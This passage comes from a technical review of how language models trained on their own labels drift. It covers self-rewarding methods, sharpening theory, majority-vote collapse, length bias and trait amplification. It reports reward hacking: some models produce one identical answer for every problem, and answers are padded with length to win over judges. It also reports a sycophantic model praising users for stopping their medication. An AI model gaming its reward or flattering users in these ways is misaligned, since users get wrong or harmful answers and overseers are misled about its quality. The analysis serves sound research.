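| Implicit reward, relative to the previous round's model | 13.73 | 17.66 |
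| PairRM, a separate reward model | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| The current model's likelihood alone | 12.83 | 12.35 |

An answer can be likely just because it is short or uses common phrases. Dividing its probability by its probability under π_init removes much of this effect, leaving what preference training has changed.

SPA keeps uncertain pairs but lowers the target probability from 1 to 0.9 for the least confident tenth. It measures confidence with an exaggerated version of the current model, which extends the change from the reference model a little further in the same direction. These refinements added about one point to the final length-controlled win rate, and the rest of the gain came from the basic loop.

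| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.58 | 4.72 | 901 |
| DPO on 2,000 labels | 9.03 | 7.68 | 1,802 |
| First round | 11.88 | 12.95 | 2,150 |
| Second round | 16.23 | 19.94 | 2,749 |
| Third round | 15.39 | 21.13 | – |

After one round, the model matched the 11.75% that DPO reached with all of UltraFeedback's labels, and after two it was well ahead. The third round used the most prompts but improved only the plain win rate, which isn't corrected for length. The length-controlled rate fell 0.8 points, too little to count as a decline, since different samples of 2,000 labels gave rates from 13.8% to 16.4% after two rounds. Still, Kim and colleagues saw no reason to go past two rounds with larger models. On Llama-3-8B, the loop raised the plain win rate from 25.4% to 34.8% but the length-controlled rate only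 from 24.2% to 25.0%, so most of the plain rate's improvement probably came from longer answers.

The answers grew longer even though Kim and colleagues had limited training answers to 300 tokens. In a separate run, they also subtracted a length penalty from the implicit reward. This reduced the average length after two rounds to 2,448 characters but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.2% to 14.5%.

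The extra length can contain errors, as one of their examples shows. Asked who Larry Page is, the original model correctly wrote that he had studied at the University of Michigan. SPA's answer is several times longer, but it wrongly places his first degree at Stanford and lists him as *Time*'s Person of the Year. Kim and colleagues present the SPA answers as more detailed and informative, and a judge that doesn't check facts might rate them that way too. One example isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but neither the implicit reward nor the win rate would reliably detect them.

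The benefit of the loop depended on how many labels it started with. With about 500 labels, two rounds added 2.5 points to the length-controlled win rate. With 1,000 they added 4.7 points, and with 2,000 or 6,000 the gain was about 7. These results are consistent with the loop extending the initial preferences but not being able to replace them.

### Models that grade their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead prompted the model to grade each answer in words. They told it to write a short justification and then give a total of up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

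The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had an earlier version of the model grade existing answers, and kept only the grades that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had. In each round that followed, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each, graded every answer three times and averaged the grades. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair, unless their scores were equal.

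| Model | New self-labelled pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average length in characters | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| M2 | 3,964 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| M3 | 6,942 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The paper counts three iterations, but M1 learned only from the starting data, so there were just two rounds of self-labelling. The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and the win rate isn't corrected for length, so it is hard to tell how much the answers improved. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and favoured the later models by growing margins, though length can sway people too.

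The last column interested Yuan and colleagues most, because a model that becomes a better judge can give itself better labels in the next round. The model received no new grading examples during the loop, so they suggest that its general progress in following instructions carried over to grading. But two rounds of self-labelling added only three points of agreement, on a test set of 541 examples, whereas the original grading examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The wording of the grading prompt mattered far more than self-labelling. Before the model had seen any grading examples, agreement was 65.1% with their prompt and 26.6% with an alternative five-point prompt.

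Other skills declined slightly while the win rate rose. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics, from 57.5% to 53.1% on difficult science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues consider these scores roughly stable and point out that the training prompts were largely unrelated to these tasks. The loop also did not improve mathematics and logical reasoning on AlpacaEval, so they conclude that it mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

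### When winners and losers grow alike

Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, but they tested only one model for two rounds. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran self-rewarding for four rounds on five models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Wang and colleagues' own method in the last column.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Temporal method, two rounds |
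|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| Llama 8B | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 | 27.94 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 | 34.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 | 30.58 |
| Llama 70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 | 38.70 |

The smallest model hardly improved. Qwen made almost all of its gains in the first round, and the two larger Llama models made most of theirs in the first two. Mistral was the exception, with its largest gain in the third. Answers don't necessarily keep getting longer, since Llama 8B's grew from 1,324 to 1,865 characters over three rounds and then barely changed.

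Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the winning and losing answers in each pair becoming more alike. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and preference training also tends to make its answers less varied. With Llama 8B, the gap between winners' and losers' scores from an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine over the four rounds.

The gradient of DPO's loss shows why this slows learning. For one pair it is

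−β · (1 − σ(g)) · [∇ log π(winner) − ∇ log π(loser)]

where g is the gap in implicit reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. At the start of each round the model is identical to its reference, so g is 0 and the middle factor is 0.5. The size of the update then depends on the bracket. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, almost any change that makes one likelier makes the other likelier too, and the two terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The proof treats text as if it varied continuously, which it doesn't, but the cancellation is plausible without it. It also fits the finding in work on delta learning that a student learns less when the gap in quality is small.

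Their remedy takes losers from the past and winners from the future:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the winner. The loser is the lowest-scoring answer from either model.
3. A temporary copy of the current model trains on these pairs. This is the "future" model.
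4. The temporary model writes seven more answers. If the current model grades the best of them above the winner, it becomes the new winner.
5. The current model trains on the revised pairs, and the temporary copy has no further use.

Each round includes two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. On Llama 8B it led by eight points. Most of the lead came from the past model, because four rounds with old losers but no future winners reached 25.73%. (Other variants, such as CREAM, instead regularise training so that a model's preferences stay consistent between rounds.)

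Drawing losers from the original model has the same weakness as source labels, because a student can fit them by avoiding that model's habits, such as its shorter answers. Llama 3B's plain win rate was 3.4% with ordinary self-rewarding and 8.2% with the temporal method, but its length-controlled rate was nearly the same with both. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with an outside one, AutoJ-13B. In that setup, the second round of the temporal method raised Llama 8B's plain win rate from 31.3% to 35.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. A large difference between winners and losers keeps the model learning, but part of what it learns may be to write longer answers.

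### A theory with likelihood as the reward

These experiments leave open why a model should improve at all when no new information about preferences enters the loop. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the model's reward for an answer is its own log-probability:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

Here t counts the rounds. In each round the model maximises this reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from its current probabilities. With unlimited data, the result is

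π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

This sharpens the model, making likely answers more likely and the others less likely. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the new probability of A is 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66.

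| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one round | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After two rounds | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |

Two rounds raise the chance of answer A from 50% to 87% and lower the chance of answer B from 30% to 11%. These changes are the same whichever answer is best, because the calculation doesn't take quality into account. If B is best, the two rounds make the model less likely to give the best answer. Labels based on a majority vote among a model's own answers carry a similar risk of collapse.

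Across many such prompts, with A the best answer on 70% of them and B on the rest, the average chance of getting the best answer would rise from 44% to 53% and then to 64%, and further rounds would bring it close to 70%. Benchmark scores would rise steadily and then level off, even as the chance of getting the best answer fell toward zero on the 30% of prompts where B is best.

Repetition adds little in this idealised setting. Two rounds with β = 1 raise every probability to the fourth power, as does a single round with β = 1/3. With limited data, however, many small steps may be more reliable than one large step, which Fu and colleagues set out to prove.

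### The influence of the starting model

Their analysis measures how spread out the starting model's answers are:

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / π₀(y₀* | x)

where y₀* is the answer that the starting model considers most likely. In the three-answer example, κ starts at 2 and falls to 1.5 and then 1.2. For longer texts it can be enormous. If the likeliest answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.00003 and κ₀ is about 38,000.

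Fu and colleagues say a round fails on a prompt if the model still gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half. They prove that on the hardest problems, the share of prompts on which one round fails is at least on the order of √(κ₀ log |Π| / n), where n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of models that training could choose between, and κ₀ is larger when the model's answers are more spread out. A model with widely spread answers therefore needs very many pairs to concentrate on one answer in a single round.

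The main theorem covers T rounds of n pairs each. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is no greater than the order of

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

leaving out logarithmic factors. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and the runner-up, over all prompts and rounds, and c is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, which in their view explains why self-rewarding works.

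But the starting model also affects c, because Fu and colleagues define c as a minimum over every round, including round zero. κ₀ therefore can't exceed 1/c, so the first term is always at least as large as the second. If n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the first term is 10, and the second is at most 10 after one round, 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three. The sum in brackets falls from at most 20 to nearly 10, and can never go below 10. In this bound, repetition can reduce the error by at most half, and a starting model with very unlikely favourites still weakens the guarantee by lowering c.

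A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns how much probability the model gives its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is good. In the three-answer example, the first round counts as a success even if B is the best answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference, but they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The result can be a safeguard only if likely answers are good ones, which the theorem doesn't establish.

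The theory also doesn't describe the systems that inspired it very closely. Its reward is the log-probability of an answer, whereas SPA compares the current model with its initial version. When Kim and colleagues used likelihood alone, the model gained the least. Yuan and colleagues prompted their model to grade its own answers. Each extra token can only lower an answer's log-probability, so the theory's reward generally favours short answers, but answers from SPA and the self-rewarding models more than doubled in length. Fu and colleagues cite work in which raw log-probabilities outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks, so their theory may be a better guide to reasoning than to chat.

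### When likely answers are good ones

Fu and colleagues build on *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, in which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analysed the same reward for a single round. Huang and colleagues explicitly make the crucial assumption that a model's most likely answer is a useful form of hidden knowledge.

A model can miss such an answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first word is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. "Yes" has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with it has probability 0.2. "No" has only one continuation, so that complete answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, starts with "yes" and misses the likeliest complete answer. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the likeliest answer when its probability exceeds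 one half. Sharpening a model to that point therefore lets greedy decoding find an answer that the model could already recognise but might not have written.

They also prove that the number of samples needed grows with the quantity that Fu and colleagues call κ₀. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand comes up about once in a thousand attempts, and the model can't learn from it until it appears. Deliberately exploring unusual answers can reduce the number of samples needed in some cases.

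To test the assumption, Huang and colleagues had language models answer each question in a set of mathematics, logic and science tasks 50 times, and kept the answer with the highest log-probability. On every task, this beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Correct answers also tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones for every combination of model and task that the researchers examined. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on its likeliest answers raised its accuracy by 19% over greedy decoding on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run.

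In some cases accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. Llama-3.2-3B was too weak on some tasks for its log-probabilities to reliably indicate which answers were correct. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's most likely answers were often short and skipped the reasoning needed to get the right result. The log-probability of the chosen answer cannot fall with more attempts, so these runs seemed to be improving when judged by log-probability. Huang and colleagues could see the fall in accuracy because the questions had known answers.

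## How self-training entrenches errors

Models that label their own data usually train without known answers to check against, so their mistakes can build up unnoticed. Self-training drift is the growing departure of a self-trained model from the judges' preferences over rounds of self-labelling. It takes several forms:

- Confirmation bias: the model gives a wrong label, learns it, and gives it again with more confidence.
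- Amplification of a trait: a habit such as flattery gets stronger each round, even if no single label is clearly wrong.
- Loss of variety: the model's answers become more and more alike.
- Optimisation against a flawed score: the model finds answers that score well without being better.

One form of drift can occur without the others. For example, a model can become more flattering while its answers stay varied, or lose variety while its accuracy rises. A growing trait counts as drift only if the judges don't want more of it.

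### Confirmation bias in image classification

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call it confirmation bias when a network overfits to its own wrong labels. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, using the true labels of only 500 or 4,000 pictures. After each pass through the data, they labeled the remaining pictures with the network's latest predictions.

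The pseudo-labels were soft, and soft labels alone do little to change a model, but the loss also had a term that rewards confident predictions. This term pushes each prediction towards the class that already has the highest probability, so the network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Its confidence about the pictures it got wrong rose sharply during training.

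| Validation error (%) | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 true labels in every batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Blended pictures | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

When 500 pictures had true labels, an ordinary batch of 100 contained about one of those pictures, so pseudo-labels dominated every update. Guaranteeing 16 truly labeled pictures per batch cut the error by a third. Training on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions, keeps a network from becoming overconfident. Doing both cut the error by about three quarters.

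Training on the true labels alone gave a test error of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore helped when the network had enough true labels and seems to have hurt when it didn't. The comparison is rough because the runs without pseudo-labels used stronger data augmentation.

### A length bias that passes the confidence filter

A preference predictor can entrench an error while its average accuracy hardly changes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 800 of 1,000 pairs. The predictor is biased towards length, so it is right on 95% of those 800 but only 30% of the other 200. A confidence filter then keeps 820 pairs.

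| | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct labels in the pool | 760 (95%) | 60 (30%) | 820 (82%) |
| Kept by the filter | 700 | 120 | 820 |
| Correct labels among those kept | 665 (95%) | 12 (10%) | 677 (83%) |

Accuracy is about the same before and after filtering. But among the remaining pairs, the longer answer is labeled the winner in 773 (94%), although it is actually better in 85%.

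For pairs where the shorter answer is better, the filter made the labels less accurate, removing 48 of the 60 correct labels but only 32 of the 140 wrong ones. The threshold removes pairs on which the predictor has low confidence. A predictor biased towards longer answers has low confidence on these pairs only when something else favours the shorter answer, such as an obvious mistake in the longer one, and those are the pairs it has some chance of labelling correctly.

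A calibration check can also miss the problem. If the predictor's confidence averages 83% on both kinds of pair, it matches the overall accuracy, even though the predictor is underconfident by 12 points where the longer answer is better and overconfident by 73 points where it isn't.

In the next round, the rule "longer wins" fits 94% of the training labels. A predictor that learned only this rule would be right on 80% of the original pool, just two points below its predecessor, but it would now be wrong on every pair where the shorter answer is better. The averages for SSRM, which self-trains reward models for text, similarly hid losses on difficult conversations. More unlabelled data doesn't correct a systematic error, as PerSPL's losses without centring showed.

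The damage grows if the predictor is also used to train the model that writes the answers. As the answers get longer, extra length helps less often. The rule of preferring the longer answer might then be right in only 60% of pairs, but the predictor would still agree with its own labels as much as before.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Drift is easier to measure in mathematics, because researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them for testing. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and used the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it ended in that answer and 0 otherwise.

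Training then raises the probability of solutions whose reward is above the average for their problem. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625, so each of those 20 is 0.375 above average and each of the other 12 is 0.625 below. In effect, the model learns to prefer every majority solution to every minority one. Once all 32 agree, these differences are zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

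At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers. With each of three sets of training problems, the model roughly doubled its accuracy on separate competition problems. With two of the sets, its best result matched that of a model rewarded for correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at three quarters of the level reached with correct answers, then fell.

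As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped. The model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the majority reward, because identical answers always agree. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a smaller model settled on the answer 1. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

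*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting tested, and the most stable settings only delayed the fall to about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Training degraded more slowly when the reward came from majority voting or one measure of certainty.

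Their theory describes what happens on a single problem. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version, a fully optimised round gives

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. This is the same sharpening, applied to final answers instead of whole texts. He and colleagues conclude that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. These assumptions alone don't guarantee convergence to 1, because a probability can keep rising and level off below 1.

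The experiments broadly fit the theory. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. The model's usual answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its usual answer stayed the same and the model only became more confident in it.

Collecting more votes doesn't help if the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%. The wrong answer gets more votes than the right one in about two thirds of 16-vote samples, four fifths of 64-vote samples and almost all 1,000-vote samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run on competition problems. Nearly all the labels in that run were wrong, and agreement among the model's answers approached 100% while its accuracy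 fell to zero.

### Labels that change with the model

Wrong labels do less damage if they stay fixed than if they change as the model trains. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With 30% of the labels wrong, most models learned nearly as well as with none wrong, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. When the reward instead came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved, although a general-purpose Qwen model made gains in science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

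That contrast could also arise because at least 30% of the fixed labels were correct. In a cleaner comparison, Shafayat and colleagues collected majority answers from the original model once and trained on those stored answers, without using ground-truth answers. Training was much more stable than with current majority votes and reached similar accuracy. This is probably because stored labels differ from problem to problem, so a model that gives the same answer to everything earns little reward. Under current majority votes, it would earn the maximum.

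The results of self-training also depend on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-3B gained little from majority voting until they first trained it to imitate worked reasoning. It gained most when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Both kinds of training used outside information, so these gains don't show that a weak model can improve its own labels.

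### Why collapse depends on the number of problems

He and colleagues found that training was stable over 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. They also trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. It never learned the correct answers to those problems but still improved on other tests, so some early gains must come from something other than correct labels. One explanation they cite is that early training teaches the model the expected format.

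Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of why the number of problems matters. Imagine N problems with two possible answers each, + and −, and suppose the model initially favours + on half of them and − on the others. Let z_i be the log-odds of answering + on problem i, where

z_i = u_i + λv

The part u_i belongs to that problem alone, while v is common to all problems and λ sets its influence. A change in v could be a preference for a certain number or for short answers. Training on a problem changes its own u_i, but training on any problem changes v. With more problems, each u_i gets a smaller share of the training, so the model stays undecided for longer and a small chance imbalance in v has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the model gives the same answer to all of them:

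N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F])

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance. With three votes per problem, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the average push towards an answer with probability p, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value this push can take. For δ = 0.01 the formula gives:

| Starting probability of each problem's favourite answer | Critical number, λ = 0.1 | Critical number, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
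| 0.6 | about 660 | about 170 |
| 0.7 | about 3,400 | about 850 |
| 0.8 | no collapse | no collapse |

In this theory, a model that starts above a probability of about 0.79 is safe from collapse with any number of problems. Ding also tested a small neural network of the type used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory predicted whether individual networks would collapse no better than predicting collapse every time.

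A shared direction also explains why length is such a persistent problem in preference learning. Almost any prompt allows a longer answer, so a predictor that scores longer answers higher pushes the writing model towards length on almost every prompt. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines the opposite case, where majority-vote rewards can track rewards for correct answers despite many wrong votes. It examines whether the errors in a batch have a shared component. Errors without one should largely cancel, as random label errors do in ordinary preference data.

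### Traits over repeated rounds

Majority voting rewards agreement directly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait also grows when each model trains on text written by the one before it. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, sycophancy and contempt for humanity. An AI judge scored each trait from 1 to 100 after every cycle. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model given the trait.

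In most experiments, a fresh copy of the original model imitated its predecessor's text, and the traits usually held steady or faded. When the text was free-form documents, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. With chat answers, optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it but faded with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the runs that had shown growth, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of the 170 repeats that kept the same first model and in 1 of the 170 that retrained it.

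The preference experiments used DPO on pairs built as follows:

1. In the first cycle, the preferred answers come from 100 examples of the trait. The original model's answers to the same prompts are the rejected ones.
2. In every later cycle, the previous cycle's model writes the preferred answers and the original model writes the rejected ones.
3. The model trains on 40 to 160 of these pairs. In one version, training continues from the previous cycle's model, and in the other it restarts from the original.

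Roe and colleagues build the comparisons on the assumption that newer text beats the original model's text, to imitate users who keep preferring the latest model. No human or AI judge chooses between the answers, so the experiments can't show whether a model's own judgements would favour the trait.

When training continued from cycle to cycle, optimism and bliss grew under most settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely grew. Optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back. The growth mostly disappeared when training was restarted.

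Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training. But one of their tests suggests that continual training alone isn't enough, because a model that kept imitating its own documents without restarting showed no amplification.

Simple arithmetic can explain both results. Suppose the original model has 0 units of a trait and the first model trained on it has 1. A fresh model that imitates the first one's text gets to about 1 at most, and a model that imitates its own text should stay about the same. Preference training instead pushes the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, which here is 1. Suppose each cycle adds half that difference. If each cycle continues from the last model, the trait goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, because the difference widens as the model moves. If each cycle restarts from 0, the trait goes from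 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25. Restarts would produce growth only if one cycle added more than the whole difference. Consistent with this, the one restart setting where Roe and colleagues report amplification combined a large set of pairs with a constant learning rate, and the growth there stopped after the second cycle.

The trait's growth usually damaged the text. Some imitation runs ended in repeated emojis or short fragments, which would make the fault obvious to users. Continual preference training did less damage, and its texts mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible next words rose with the trait at first and fell only in runs that became incoherent, so the trait grew without an early loss of variety.

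A sycophantic model trained by imitation is a worrying exception to the link with incoherence, because it stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate for growth in preference training but didn't include it in those experiments. They also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so the rarity of growth in their results doesn't show that it would be rare in a large company's training.

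### Whether a model's taste changes with its writing

A self-labelling loop could speed up if training changed a model's judgement along with its writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether this happens with predictable prose. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Each copy wrote short stories, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured predictability by how well a language model could predict each word, on average.

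The writing became more predictable. As measured by the other family's untrained model, later OLMo-2 stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the earliest ones, and later Zephyr stories were about 24% to 25% less surprising. But when the question was which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as a percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a larger change, but the 95% upper bound is about five points even for pairs that differ widely in predictability.

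Other biases changed more. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both model families became more likely to pick the longer one. By the end of training, their choices also depended more on the order of the two stories. When asked which story was better, Zephyr developed a stronger preference for longer stories, while OLMo-2 developed a stronger preference for shorter ones.

Training also made the judges unreliable when asked which text was more creative. Before training, the two families' models preferred a story to a scrambled version of its words 95% and 88% of the time. After training, every judge preferred the story less than 50% of the time, and one chose the scrambled words in 87% of pairs. All of them still passed the same test when asked which text was better. A self-labelling loop that relied on the model's judgments of creativity could therefore go wrong even if its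 general judgments of quality stayed sound.

However, these models had not trained on their own judgments, and none judged stories written by models from its own family. The study therefore tests only one possible link in a self-training loop, and only for predictability. Drift can also occur without a change in preferences, since a constant preference for long answers can make a model's writing longer every round.

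### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in too many ways for direct comparison, but several of them also ran versions that differed in one main respect.

| Study | More stable | Less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Arazo and colleagues | At least 16 true labels in every batch | About one true label in every batch |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Majority answers stored from the original model | Majority answers from the current model |
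| He and colleagues (2026) | 128 problems or fewer | 512 problems or more |
| Roe and colleagues | Preference training restarts each cycle | Preference training continues |

Fresh data is risky mainly when the labels change with it. The model kept writing new solutions in both of Shafayat and colleagues' versions, but it collapsed rapidly only in the one with current labels. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, restarting limited how much of one cycle's change carried over to the next. But restarting doesn't correct wrong labels, so a fresh predictor trained on the pairs in the length example would learn the same bias from the stored labels.

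The chat methods that label their own answers combine several of the riskier choices, namely new answers, labels from the current model and continued preference training. SPA's comparison with the model from before preference training also resembles Roe and colleagues' contrast between the latest model and the original, although SPA's first 2,000 labels come from outside the model. Researchers usually stop these methods after two to four rounds, so their results provide little evidence about longer training.

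An outside signal helps only if it covers the pairs with the errors. In the length example, suppose a developer adds 100 true labels for randomly chosen pairs. The shorter answer is better in about 20 of them. With the 12 correct pseudo-labels, that makes 32 correct labels for pairs where the shorter answer is better, against 108 wrong ones. The correct labels would outweigh the wrong ones only if each true label counted nearly five times as much as a pseudo-label, or if the developer sought out pairs in which the predictor confidently prefers the longer answer.

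## Checks that limit drift

Checking every automatic label by hand would cost as much as collecting human labels. Most safeguards therefore rely on an assumption about the wrong labels, for example that models will disagree about them or that they occur at random, and work only if that assumption is true.

### Agreement between models

A confident model can still be wrong, so some methods also check whether several models agree. *LEASE*, a method for robots that learn from recorded behaviour, trains three reward models on the same 100 judged pairs. It also trains a model of how the robot moves and uses it to generate new segments to compare. A generated pair must pass two tests before the reward models train on it. The average predicted probability of the favoured segment must exceed 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the standard deviation of the three predictions must be below 0.05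 or 0.08. For example, predictions of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.75 average 0.91, which would pass a threshold of 0.85, but their standard deviation is 0.11, so *LEASE* drops the pair.

On three tasks with a simulated hand, 85.4% of the pseudo-labels were right without any filter, 86.0% with the confidence test, 85.1% with the disagreement test and 87.4% with both. (The paper's text puts the gains on the three tasks at 2.8% to 6.9%, but its own figures give 0.5 to 3.4 points.)

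The filter sometimes made a larger difference to the trained agents. On one running task, the agent scored 59.1 with the 100 judgements alone, 54.5 with unfiltered pseudo-labels added, and 60.2 with filtered ones. Across six walking, hopping and running datasets, filtered pseudo-labels raised the average score from 59.4 to 64.4 with one training algorithm, about the same as the score with 2,000 judgements. With another algorithm, the average rose only from 65.2 to 66.4, compared with 77.9 for 2,000 judgements.

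The LEASE paper also proves a bound on the reward model's error:

expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + model complexity term + sampling term

Here η is the share of wrong labels among the pseudo-labels and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. Generating more pairs shrinks the sampling term but does not change ηΩ. The theorem takes η as given, so a developer can't use it to check whether the filter has removed the wrong labels.

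Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, applied a similar idea to language models that label their own answers. In each round, the current model and its predecessor both rank five answers to every prompt, normally by implicit reward. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the two rankings agree on eight of them, the agreement rate for that prompt is 0.8. The program averages the rate over all prompts to get a single number, C. It then trains on the answers that the current model ranked best and worst, with the loss

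C · L(best ≻ worst) + (1 − C) · L(worst ≻ best)

This is the same as lowering the target probability for the best answer from 1 to C.

Because C is an average, it softens every label in a round equally. A pair the two versions disagree on gets the same target as a pair they agree on, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as learning less from doubtful pairs. They report that C started at 0.39. When the target is below 0.5, the loss slightly favours the answer the model ranked worst.

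The method nevertheless prevented a collapse. The table gives Llama-3's average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
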